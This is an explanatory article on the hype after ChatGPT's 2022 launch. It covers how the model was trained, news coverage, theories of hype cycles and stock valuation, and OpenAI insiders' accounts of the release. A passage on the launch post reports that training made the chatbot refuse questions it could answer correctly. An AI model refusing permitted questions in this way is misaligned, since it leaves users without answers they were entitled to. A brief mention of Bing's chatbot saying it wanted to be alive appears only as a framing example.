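# Hype around new AI products: how free release and news coverage shaped public and investor expectations

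## What was released in November 2022, and what "hype" means

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a computer program that holds a conversation in written language. The American company OpenAI released it online for free on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Over the following months, journalists, investors and much of the public came to expect far more of generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. The phrase "ChatGPT hype" implies that these expectations were too high and that somebody talked them up, but people still disagree about whether the expectations were sound and what raised them.

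### The product on its first day

ChatGPT generates text with a large language model. Engineers build such a model by splitting an enormous amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well. To answer a question, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, the communication researcher Nick Diakopoulos describes this as "walking down the line statistically".

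That is a fair account of how the model produces text, but it does not settle what the model can do. Much of the disagreement over hype is about whether one can be inferred from the other. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how chatbots came to be hyped, starts from the same mechanism and concludes that language models "are not designed to represent the world", so nobody should be surprised when they get facts wrong. Chatbots did make such errors, but predicting text well may require a model to keep track of much of what the text is about, and we cannot work out how much from the mechanism alone.

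A raw language model only continues the text it receives. OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post how it turned one into a chatbot. The company started with a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. The model learned from sample conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model, a "reward model", that scores answers as the trainers would, and then trained the chatbot to give answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

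OpenAI had already applied the method to an earlier model, InstructGPT. The post compares the two models' answers to a question OpenAI chose, which falsely assumes that Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and described how excited he was. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then answered as if he had come in 2015.

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a web page with a text box, free to use without an invitation. The company called it a research preview, asked for feedback, and offered up to $500 in credits in a contest for reporting problems. In its launch post, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", that a small change of wording can change the reply, and that the model usually guesses what an ambiguous question means when it should ask for clarification. Sam Altman,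 OpenAI's chief executive, called ChatGPT an "early demo" in an announcement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces. Staff expected little, and according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week.

The launch post contains little wild exaggeration. Altman predicted that language interfaces would be "a big deal", and Bareis reads the words "Ask me anything" on ChatGPT's landing page as an invitation to treat the program as all-knowing. But the screenshot of that page dates from 2023, after the excitement had begun.

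### A short timeline

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
- 6 to 8 February 2023: Google announces its own chatbot, Bard, on the 6th, and Microsoft a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot inside it on the 7th. News coverage of chatbots reaches its first peak.
- 27 January 2025: Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fall 17% in a day. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has just released a strong model, free to download, that it reports having trained cheaply.
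- November and early December 2026: Shares with a stake in AI fall heavily over several weeks.

Coverage peaked on 7 and 8 February 2023 and then stayed at more than twice its late-January level, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021*, which summarises the article counts in Columbia Journalism Review. Other ways of measuring give other dates. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, sorted articles into ten topics and found that stories about companies' new technology spiked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February, while stories about regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May. Bareis, who read *New York Times* articles and did not measure the volume of coverage, places the height of the frenzy in March, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

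The 2026 sell-off also came in steps. On 5 November the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its last high, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 fell by more than another 4% on 25 November, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). Stocks fell again on 4 December.

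### What counts as hype

In everyday speech, people call something "hype" when they think it has misled others. Scholars have tried to define the term more carefully, but they disagree about whether hype must involve exaggeration and whether it must end in disappointment.

Powers (2012), in *Notes on Hype*, includes disappointment in the definition of hype, describing it as "a state of anticipation" that circulating promotion creates and that results in "a crisis of value". Value here includes reputation and attention as well as money. Powers's cases come mostly from pop music. In 2007 a Florida band called The Black Kids, with four recorded songs and no record contract, won praise from music blogs and then from *The New York Times*, until another blog demanded that the hype stop. This counts as hype even if no one lied about the band, because people expected more than four songs could deliver.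 Powers also notes that calling something hype is a way of attacking it, and that the person who does so claims to see through what others believe.

Bareis starts from Powers's definition but centers it on exaggeration. In this version, hype is a social process in which people stage and circulate a promise of future value that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible", with a strong appeal to emotion, and a crash need not follow. Bareis objects to Powers that somebody always profits from hype, even as it wanes, because money only changes hands. This objection is partly mistaken, because a crisis of value does not require everyone to lose, and Powers was not talking only about money. Money also doesn't simply change hands when a share price halves. The lost market value goes to nobody, though whoever sold early keeps the gain. But Bareis's objection is still useful, because promoters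 can get investment and political attention whether or not a crash ever comes.

Under Powers's definition, an observer in early 2023 could not have known whether the excitement about ChatGPT was hype, because that depended on what happened later. Bareis's definition can be applied immediately, but someone has to judge a promise implausible before the outcome is known, and that judgement can be badly wrong when a technology improves quickly.

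The media researcher Peter Vasterman tried to avoid the problem in 2005 by defining a "media-hype" purely as a wave of news, whether or not the coverage is overblown. One event sets off the wave, and newsrooms then enlarge it by reacting to their own coverage. Powers doubts that this definition avoids judgement, because a researcher still has to decide when journalists have stopped reporting events and begun making news. Bareis rejects the definition outright and treats exaggeration as central to hype.

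*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) falls somewhere between them. It describes hype as inflated promises "often followed by disappointment", so disappointment need not follow. Its example is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a system able to do any intellectual task a human can. Promises about it are so vague and concern a future so distant that no present result can refute them. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype". If that is right, some hype may never lead to the crisis that Powers's definition requires.

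A workable definition of hype is a rise in attention together with exaggerated claims about what a technology will do. Without the exaggeration, the word would just be a disparaging term for interest. The definition leaves out disappointment so that it remains an open question whether a fall follows, as in the consultancy Gartner's well-known "hype cycle" chart.

### Beliefs about ability and beliefs about money

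Hype about AI can inflate two kinds of expectations. Capability expectations are beliefs about what AI systems can do or will soon be able to do. Commercial expectations are beliefs about how much revenue and profit AI will bring, and to which firms. People who talk of an "AI bubble" tend to confuse the two, as if a fall in share prices showed that the software does not work.

Expectations of a technology can prove too low while expectations of the companies selling it prove too high. Suppose a model turns out better than anyone expected, but five companies can each build one as good. They compete, prices fall, and most of the benefit goes to users. People who underrated the technology and people who overpaid for shares in it are then both wrong, and they may be the same people. The DeepSeek shock was a small version of this. A capable model at a low reported cost was good news about capability,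 but investors read it as bad news for Nvidia, which sells expensive chips.

The worries journalists reported in autumn 2026 were also mostly about money. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) lists financing, delays in building data centres, returns on AI spending, and the fear that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the US expected to add in 2028. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) reports that on 4 December investors were asking whether AI sales could cover the sector's infrastructure bills. Same-day explanations of market moves are partly guesswork. Still, investors can doubt that revenue will cover the construction and also think the models are very good.

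Free public release, meaning a working product online that anyone can use at no charge, affects beliefs about what the product can do more directly than beliefs about what it will earn. Someone who typed a question into ChatGPT in December 2022 got first-hand evidence of what it could do, but none of what anyone would pay for it.

### Four things that could have raised expectations

The simplest explanation for the rise in expectations is the quality of the product. Perhaps people expected more of AI because the chatbot was better than they had thought possible, in which case they were just learning what AI could do. On this view, the chatbot would have impressed anyone who saw it, whatever its price or publicity.

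Free access is a different explanation, since other companies had comparable systems that the public could not use. The Decoder's launch-day report, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, mentions Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's sister company DeepMind. DeepMind had also trained Sparrow with human feedback and had given it internet access to check its answers, but held it back for safety reasons. Google offered its own model, LaMDA, only in a test environment. Access alone was not enough either. Meta's BlenderBot came out in August 2022 and, according to Bareis, flopped because it gave wrong answers.

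News coverage is the third candidate, and it can work through its volume or its framing. Framing is the choice of which aspects of an event to stress, made through a story's topic, its wording and the people it quotes. When a *New York Times* columnist published a long exchange with Bing's chatbot in February 2023, the headline quoted the chatbot's statement that it wanted to be alive. Another editor could have run the same transcript as a story about a faulty product or about Microsoft's haste. A story has a benefit frame if it mainly stresses what a technology offers, and a cost frame if it mainly stresses limits and harms.

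"Frame" also has a technical meaning in linguistics. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, count "semantic frames", the small standard situations that words call up. "Warning", for example, calls up a speaker who warns and a topic of the warning. Counting these frames shows what kinds of sentences AI appears in, which is related to a story's slant but is not the same thing.

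The last form of hype is promotion by companies and investors through product announcements, funding deals, and executives' predictions. Three days after the launch, Elon Musk told his followers that ChatGPT was "scary good". The Decoder credits Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, announced at the end of January 2023, with raising the average level of coverage.

All four arrived within about ten weeks. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, which tracks online news around the world, shows mentions starting on launch day, rising sharply from 4 December, holding steady until 4 January and then climbing in nearly a straight line. Online searches for ChatGPT followed almost the same curve, so the timing alone doesn't show whether news coverage prompted people to search or public interest prompted journalists to write. The January climb began weeks before the Microsoft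 deal and a month before Bard and the new Bing, so those announcements may have steepened it but did not start it.

Ryazanov and colleagues found that media attention to AI on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They note that coverage had already been growing since the mid-2010s, and they do not claim that ChatGPT caused the changes in language they found.

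The causes also reinforced one another. Users posted screenshots, which made news, and the news brought in more users. Their numbers gave Microsoft and Google a reason to rush out their own products, and every launch brought more articles. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counts 748 headlines in December and 2,716 in February, and attributes part of the increase to the series of AI launches. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained to Columbia Journalism Review that reporting on the technology tends to follow what companies say it will do.

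Data on news coverage sometimes includes promotion. Of the 24,827 articles that Xian and colleagues collected as news, 3,076 came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, two services that distribute companies' press releases. About an eighth of the coverage is therefore promotion, not counting any promotional influence on the journalists who wrote the rest.

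## Theories of how expectations for a new technology rise and fall

The best-known theory of how expectations for a new technology change is the hype cycle, a chart the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. People who expect AI to fall into a "trough of disillusionment" are using a phrase from that chart. Sociologists, media researchers and economists have their own theories, and they disagree with the chart and with each other about whether a fall has to follow a boom and whether a fall requires anyone to have been foolish.

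### Gartner's hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, an analyst who had joined Gartner the year before, drew the hype cycle curve for a one-off research report. Clients and colleagues liked it, and the company made it an annual publication. The curve plots expectations against time. A possible breakthrough first attracts publicity, often before anyone can buy a usable product. Success stories then raise expectations to a peak, even as many early projects fail. In the trough that follows, products disappoint, interest wanes, and weaker suppliers merge or close. The surviving suppliers improve their products, and customers slowly learn what the technology is good for. Expectations eventually settle on a "plateau of productivity", below the peak, as ordinary businesses adopt the technology.

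Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve using their own judgement rather than a formula based on sales or press coverage, and they estimate how many years it will take to reach the plateau. Gartner sells the curve to clients as a way to tell which technologies are "emerging, overhyped and really ready for prime time". Clients can't easily check a placement, because nobody has defined how much disappointment counts as a trough. ChatGPT also fits the start of the curve badly, because Fenn put publicity before the usable product, but anyone could use ChatGPT on the day the publicity began.

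Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for the curve and found inconsistencies in the company's reports. They suggested that researchers keep the ideas of peak, disappointment and recovery but look for them within older models of how technologies age, with or without the chart. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed every Gartner chart for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). Mullany thinks people believe in the curve because their memories of how technologies caught on are biased.

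In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fell into a trough never came out. If both estimates are right, only about half of breakthrough technologies fell into a trough. An investor who holds on through a slump expecting a recovery will be disappointed more often than not.

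Hype also follows different patterns in different technologies. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared the booms in phone calls over the internet, gene therapy, and superconductors that work at relatively high temperatures. They concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot", and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact, such as a laboratory's hopes for one project and society's hopes for the whole field. Belsunces Gonçalves, drawing on this work, argues that a technology with many loosely defined uses survives disappointment better than one with a single narrow purpose, because its promoters can rebrand it or move to another use. Generative AI is very loosely defined, so on this argument one failed application should do it little damage.

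A technology may not have matured even if public expectations for it follow the whole curve. Tomoya Akiyama and two colleagues argued in 2026 that social dynamics alone can produce the curve, including its recovery.

### Promises that attract money

Sociologists of science study how promises about a technology affect people's behavior in the years before anyone can check them. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) defined expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". The word "real-time" is important because people act on a forecast in the present, by hiring, lending or choosing a research topic, and those actions have effects whether or not the forecast is right.

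In 1993, Harro van Lente described expectations for new technology as developing through a cycle of promises and requirements. Suppose some engineers promise a battery that charges in a minute. A funder accepts the promise and gives them money and a few years' freedom. The battery they hoped to build is now a requirement, with a specification and deadlines. Partial results then support the next promise. Rival laboratories start similar projects because they are afraid of being left behind, which makes the original promise look more credible. The cycle depends on people accepting the promise, whether or not it is true.

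Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, think that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when investors must keep paying although nobody has yet shown its practical value. Anyone could try ChatGPT, so in one respect it was past that point. But much of the money that followed was for models and data centres that did not yet exist, so investors in those could rely only on promises.

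Labelling a project as AI can be enough to attract resources. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) cites a study of the news agency Associated Press, where staff found a project easier to justify and to get resources for when they presented it as an "AI project" under the agency's existing AI programme, even though the work could have been the same under another name.

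If these sociologists are right, money and staff should arrive before results, and some promises should come true because people funded them. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers and their suppliers later planned their investments around that rate, which helped them keep to it. False promises also attract money, which other projects then go without.

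This theory is very hard to refute, because it holds that people mobilised behind a promise whether the promise came true or failed. It is also little help in predicting when a fall will come or how deep it will be, though Lewis and colleagues note that disappointment becomes more likely when industry commentators and other outsiders add promises to the ones the project made.

### News that feeds on itself

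Vasterman's theory of self-enlarging news waves is narrower than the sociologists' theories and easier to test. Vasterman (1995) wrote that a sudden run of stories about corruption or flesh-eating viruses might mean that the problem is getting worse, but that in many cases it has another cause. After one striking event, editors look for similar cases and print some that they would have ignored before. Officials and companies respond to the stories, and journalists report those responses too. Editors also don't want to miss a story that every competitor has. The wave ends when journalists run out of related material or another event draws them away.

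A wave of news coverage also narrows what people hear. In 1992 a cargo plane crashed into blocks of flats in the Bijlmermeer district of Amsterdam, and years later the press was still reporting on illnesses that residents connected with the crash. In a 2005 study summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists, Vasterman and two health researchers wrote that such waves keep "reinforcing over and over again one specific frame while ignoring other perspectives". Many victims referred directly to media reports when they linked their health problems to the disaster. People who hear one explanation repeatedly tend to adopt it as their own. If AI coverage works the same way, a wave that began with a chatbot's alarming or brilliant answers would make later users more likely to notice similar answers.

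The theory implies that the number of articles grows faster than the number of things to report. It fits the weeks around February 2023, when each chatbot announcement set off commentary on all the others. But a wave sustained only by earlier coverage should fade fairly soon, and the tenfold rise in attention to AI that Ryazanov and colleagues measured took place over six months. During that time, companies kept releasing products and gaining users. Self-reinforcement might explain the height of the peaks in coverage, but probably not the underlying rise.

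### Fear that rises and fades

News coverage can spread alarm as easily as enthusiasm. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, proposed a "tech panic cycle" that resembles Gartner's chart with fear on the vertical axis. The think tank's report *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) divides the cycle into four stages. At first, only specialists know the technology and few people worry. Next, campaigners raise an alarm, threatened industries and politicians take it up, and journalists publish the most dramatic claims, until fear reaches a "height of hysteria". Fear then declines as people use the technology and see that most of the predicted harm has not happened. In the last stage, the campaigners move on to something newer.

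Grady and Castro draw their evidence from printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers in the late nineteenth century blamed cheap novels for murders and suicides. In 1878 *The New York Times* warned that nobody would dare to speak freely at home near a phonograph, and in 1927 a physician in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro thought in May 2023 that the panic over generative AI was entering its most volatile stage, and they advised governments to put off any rules aimed directly at the technology.

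People now like all of these technologies, so we can't use the list to estimate how often early fears prove right. Choosing asbestos and leaded petrol instead would produce a different curve. The music example is also weaker than Grady and Castro suggest. They treat musicians' fear of unemployment as unfounded because recordings did not replace live shows, but thousands of cinema musicians lost their jobs when films gained sound. The American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings in 1942 and ended the ban in return for royalties, so in that case fear subsided partly because the musicians won a concession.

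One useful idea in Grady and Castro's cycle is that fear can grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to the size of the danger. Fear can also raise expectations, because a warning that chatbots will soon outwit everyone implies that they are very capable. Critics of such warnings use the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's inflated claims and presents them as a danger. A public in the cycle's second stage may therefore believe more of what AI companies promise than a public that is merely enthusiastic.

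### Contagious stories, and booms that build things

Economists have mostly studied expectations through share prices. Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, argued in *Irrational Exuberance* (2000) that a rising price can keep itself rising for a while. Early buyers make money, and stories of their success attract more buyers, who push the price higher. This is the usual idea of a bubble, in which prices stay above what expected future earnings can justify because buyers hope to sell to someone else for more.

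In *Narrative Economics* (2019), Shiller modelled the spread of stories with the equations epidemiologists use for infections. S is the share of people who haven't heard a story, and I is the share currently repeating it. Each week, c × S × I people start repeating the story and f × I stop, so the share repeating it grows as long as c × S is greater than f. If c is 0.5 and f is 0.25, that share grows until half the population has heard the story, then shrinks because too few new listeners remain. This happens even if the story is entirely true.

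Economic historian Carlota Perez argues that wasteful investment during a boom pays for infrastructure that people use afterwards. Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) covers five revolutions since the 1770s, including the spread of railways and, most recently, of computing. In each, investors first rush into the new industry and build far more than customers can yet pay for, and then a crash follows. The railways or cables outlast the companies that went bankrupt building them, and once governments have adapted their rules, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy over the next few decades. Perez's theory is close to Gartner's, but it applies to whole economies and explains how the boom helps the technology spread. However, it rests on only five cases, and historians can identify the turning point only well after it has passed.

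Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, of the University of Chicago, cite both Shiller and Perez as attributing these price patterns to irrational markets. That description fits Shiller better than Perez, who sees the overbuilding as eventually useful even if investors lose their money.

### How uncertainty alone can raise a price

Pástor and Veronesi's own explanation needs no irrational investors. It starts from a standard formula for the value of a share. Suppose a company will pay a dividend D next year, and the dividend will then grow by a fraction g every year. Investors require a return of r a year. A payment that is further off is worth less to them, so the price is the sum

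P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

and as long as g is below r this adds up to P = D/(r − g). The price-to-dividend ratio, P/D, is therefore 1/(r − g).

If the discount rate r is 10% and investors know that dividends will grow by 6% a year, the price-dividend ratio is 1/(0.10 − 0.06), or 25. If they instead think growth is equally likely to be 4% or 8%, average growth is still 6%, but the ratio is 16.7 in the bad case and 50 in the good one, an average of 33.3. Uncertainty raises the price by a third because the good case adds 25 to the ratio while the bad case subtracts only 8.3.

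If news then arrives that growth will be 4%, the ratio falls from 33.3 to 16.7 and the price halves, even though nobody has behaved irrationally. On a chart, this would be hard to distinguish from a burst bubble. Even if investors learned that growth would be 6%, the average they had expected, the price would fall by a quarter because 8% growth would no longer be possible.

Small changes of opinion can also move prices a lot. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share that pays $1, with growth equally likely to be 1% or 9% and r again at 10%. The share is worth $55.56, compared with $20 if investors were sure of 5% growth. If they come to see a 60% chance of slow growth, the price drops 16%, to $46.67.

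The column's simplest lesson is that valuations of AI shares will fall as the economic importance of AI becomes clearer, but the arithmetic shows only that uncertainty makes a halving possible, not that it makes one likely. In the example with 4% and 8%, the ratio rises to 50 if the news is good, and the average over both outcomes is still 33.3.

*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) gives a more extreme example. If r, the return that investors require, is 20%, a ratio of 50 requires growth of 18% a year when investors know the growth rate. If growth could instead lie anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 points, average growth of 13.06% is enough. That range runs from about 6% to 19.99%, so a company at the top of it would have to grow at almost 20% a year forever. About three-fifths of the share's value comes from the highest single percentage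 point of the range, which has a probability of 7%. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on a small chance of growth that no company has ever achieved.

Pastor and Veronesi knew that the simple formula did not suit technology companies, many of which pay no dividends, so they built a fuller model. It estimates the ratio of a company's market value to its book value, which is roughly what the company owns minus what it owes. In the model, high profits do not last for ever, because each year there is a one-in-twenty chance that competitors arrive and end them. Pastor and Veronesi applied the model to all the companies on the Nasdaq exchange on 10 March 2000, the day its index peaked, when those companies were worth 8.55 times book value. They assumed that investors required 3 percentage points a year more from shares than from safe assets. They also assumed that Nasdaq companies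 would earn, on average, 3 points a year more on their book value than companies on the older exchanges. With no uncertainty about that second figure, the model gives a ratio of 4.87. With a standard deviation of 3 points it gives 7.41, and with 3.38 points it gives the actual ratio of 8.55.

Because a model can be made to match a price by choosing the right level of uncertainty, Pastor and Veronesi checked their estimate against the volatility of prices, which they had not used to choose it. Uncertainty of 3.38 points implies that Nasdaq returns should have had a volatility of about 47% a year. Actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over that year. This is decent evidence that investors were very unsure about the future, but it does not rule out a mania, because prices are also volatile in manias. The result also depends on high profits lasting 20 years on average. If they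 lasted 15 years, investors had to expect 5 points of extra profitability instead of 3. For Amazon and the travel site Priceline, even generous assumptions about profits required implausible amounts of uncertainty. Pastor and Veronesi did not claim that investors were fully rational, only that a rational model could also account for the prices.

### When good news lowers prices

The examples so far hold r fixed. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) lets it change, which gives a different reason for prices to fall. While a new technology is small, its failure would hurt only the few companies that use it, so investors who hold many other shares ask for little extra return. Once the whole economy seems likely to adopt the technology, a disappointment would hurt nearly every company at once. Investors can no longer spread the risk, so they demand a higher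 return, and a higher r lowers the price. Suppose good news raises expected growth from 6% to 7% but also makes wide adoption so likely that r rises from 10% to 12%. The ratio falls from 25 to 20, so share prices drop by a fifth even though the technology is doing better than expected.

Investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model never expect a crash. Booms and crashes look regular afterwards because historians study the technologies that succeeded, and success raises the discount rate, which lowers share prices. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares, where volatility rose as they had predicted.

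Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran Pástor and Veronesi's model with the original code and think the fall in prices comes from a simplification. In the version that produces a bubble, the decision whether to adopt the technology is made once, on a preset date. Just before that date, a little good news can make the difference between adopting immediately and never adopting, so risk jumps. If companies can adopt whenever they like, each piece of good news only brings the expected adoption date a little closer. The required return rises slowly, higher profits outweigh that increase, and prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had also tested a flexible version and reported the same rise and fall, but in the ratio of market value to book value, which can fall while share prices rise if book value grows faster. Gutierrez and Ready could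 get a bubble from the flexible version only with settings they consider implausible.

Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the pattern in real data. If rising risk causes the fall, prices should drop while profits are still improving. In the dot-com crash, profits fell along with prices. From October 2022 to December 2025, shares held by five AI investment funds and the companies' profitability both rose, although about 70% of firms were by then using AI in some way and the higher risk should already have shown. Gutierrez and Ready acknowledge that nobody can measure how likely investors think economy-wide adoption is, so the AI evidence is only suggestive. Their data also end before the falls of autumn 2026.

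### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Share prices and profit forecasts provide the best test of these theories. If uncertainty about growth held prices up, a crash should coincide with bad news about profits, or at least with news that rules out the most optimistic outcomes. If prices fall because the whole economy has come to depend on AI, they should fall while forecasts of AI profits are still rising, and shares in other industries should also fall, though by less. If contagious stories held prices up, prices can fall without any news about profits or risk. Attention should drop first, and a survey at the peak should find buyers who thought the shares were too expensive but hoped to resell them.

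Testing the news theories requires counts of something other than coverage, such as product releases or users. Vasterman's wave would appear as coverage that keeps rising in weeks with no releases and flat use. Testing Grady and Castro's cycle requires records of both harm and worry. If worry falls while harm stays rare, that supports their theory, but if it falls after a new law or a settlement, the alarm may have helped bring about a remedy.

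One could test the sociologists' theory by comparing similar projects with and without the fashionable label to see whether the labelled ones received more money for the same results. A project's later success would not show whether its promise was sound from the start or became so because of the money.

The two theories that forecast a recovery after a fall differ on how it happens. Gartner's curve implies that a technology climbs out of its trough because suppliers improve it. Perez would expect customers to acquire cheaply what bankrupt investors had built, a process that would take years and depend on new rules. If AI shares collapsed while the data centres stayed busy under new owners, that would support Perez's theory.

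Product quality plays little part in any of these theories. If quality mainly shaped expectations, people who used the product should have changed their views more than people who only read about it, and in line with their own results. Their beliefs about particular tasks should also have held up when researchers later tested the models on those tasks. If coverage and promotion mattered most, people's beliefs should have followed what they read and heard, whether or not they had used the product.

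## Company records and insider accounts: the ChatGPT release compared with others

OpenAI's staff knew better than anyone how good ChatGPT was, and most of them expected the public to take little notice. The company had also been selling programmers access to very similar models for almost a year. The product's quality therefore can't fully explain the public response, and the way OpenAI released it probably explains some of the rest. In interviews, staff described how the company came to put a chatbot online. The release can also be compared with others from the same period, mostly by OpenAI, Google and Meta.

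### The chatbot OpenAI nearly dropped

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a system from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI sold language models and was using human feedback to make them do what users asked. It wanted a chatbot because a user's replies in a conversation show whether the last answer was good, according to Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023).

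Early testers were lukewarm. The team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, recalled that roughly a tenth of them used it every day, though two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers weren't sure what they were supposed to talk about. OpenAI had also demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and got almost no reaction.

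OpenAI shelved the chatbot and tried to build specialised ones for particular professions. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman later told *Forbes*, in an article that Willison quotes. The specialised versions went badly too, partly because OpenAI lacked the right training data. According to *Forbes*, OpenAI went back to the chatbot in November, after the alternatives had failed to catch on inside the company and tools like Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, had set off a burst of activity elsewhere.

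Fear of being beaten also played a part. *The New York Times* reported that some staff worried that rivals would release chatbots first. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, who interviewed ten current and former employees for *The Atlantic* in 2023, named the feared rival as Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic had in fact trained a chatbot called Claude in the spring of 2022, but by its own later account it had decided to use Claude for safety research before offering it to the public.

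Several people at OpenAI wanted to delay ChatGPT's release. A much stronger model, GPT-4, was already in development, and Meta had just taken down Galactica, a system for writing scientific text, after it produced false research. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, made the final decision to release ChatGPT about two weeks before the end of November, with Altman's support. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent most of the time looking for ways to make the chatbot misbehave.

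Staff remember the mood differently. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Schulman said that beta testers had positive impressions, and Fedus said that the private test had given the team confidence. Brockman's account is closer to a last resort. Either story can benefit people who have had a surprise success, by making them look far-sighted or modest.

OpenAI's actions at the time are better evidence of what it expected than people's later recollections. It launched ChatGPT with a blog post and some tweets from Altman. Within hours, users in Japan overloaded the servers while the researchers slept, and ChatGPT went down, which suggests the company had not expected so many users. Nick Turley, who runs the product, told The Verge that nobody who expected a big launch would have released it just before the holidays.

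### A low-key research preview

Inside OpenAI, the launch was a "low-key research preview". Hao and Warzel, quoted by Willison, write that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had happened. One employee told them about a betting pool on user numbers in which nobody guessed above 100,000. Staff who spoke to The Verge a year later remembered a Slack poll in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. When somebody suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic.

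These may be two separate polls, or one that people remember differently. If there was only one, at least one account is wrong about the highest guess. In both accounts, the typical guess was too low by a factor of 20 or more. Altman put the error at about a factor of ten. He told an audience of investors in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that staff guessed badly because they work on the models so much that they forget how surprising outsiders can find them. If Agarwal is right, part of the jump in public expectations was a delayed reaction to earlier progress. GPT-3 had appeared in 2020 and the models had improved steadily, but most people had never tried one. On 30 November they saw more than two years of progress at once. Their earlier expectations had been too low because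 they lacked access, and a sharp rise was the right response.

The word "preview" also lowered the stakes for OpenAI. In its launch post, OpenAI explained why it could not easily stop the chatbot from making things up. The last stage of training had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly. The company offered the chatbot free "during the research preview", without promising that it would stay free. On 1 February 2023 it began selling a $20 monthly subscription with faster and more reliable service, while keeping the free version.

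The modest label, however, applied only to the product, not to the technology. At the January event, Altman said that systems like ChatGPT were impressive at first, but that after a hundred uses "you see the weaknesses". In the same conversation, he said that the good outcome of AI was so good that anyone who talks about it sounds crazy, and that the worst was "lights-out for all of us". Listeners could have come away expecting little of ChatGPT but a great deal of later AI systems.

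### Where "100 million users" came from

The figure of a million users in five days comes from OpenAI, which could easily count its own accounts. Altman and Brockman both posted it on Twitter on 5 December. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, found no source for it other than Altman's post and warned that Altman had an incentive to promote the product, but saw no strong reason to doubt it.

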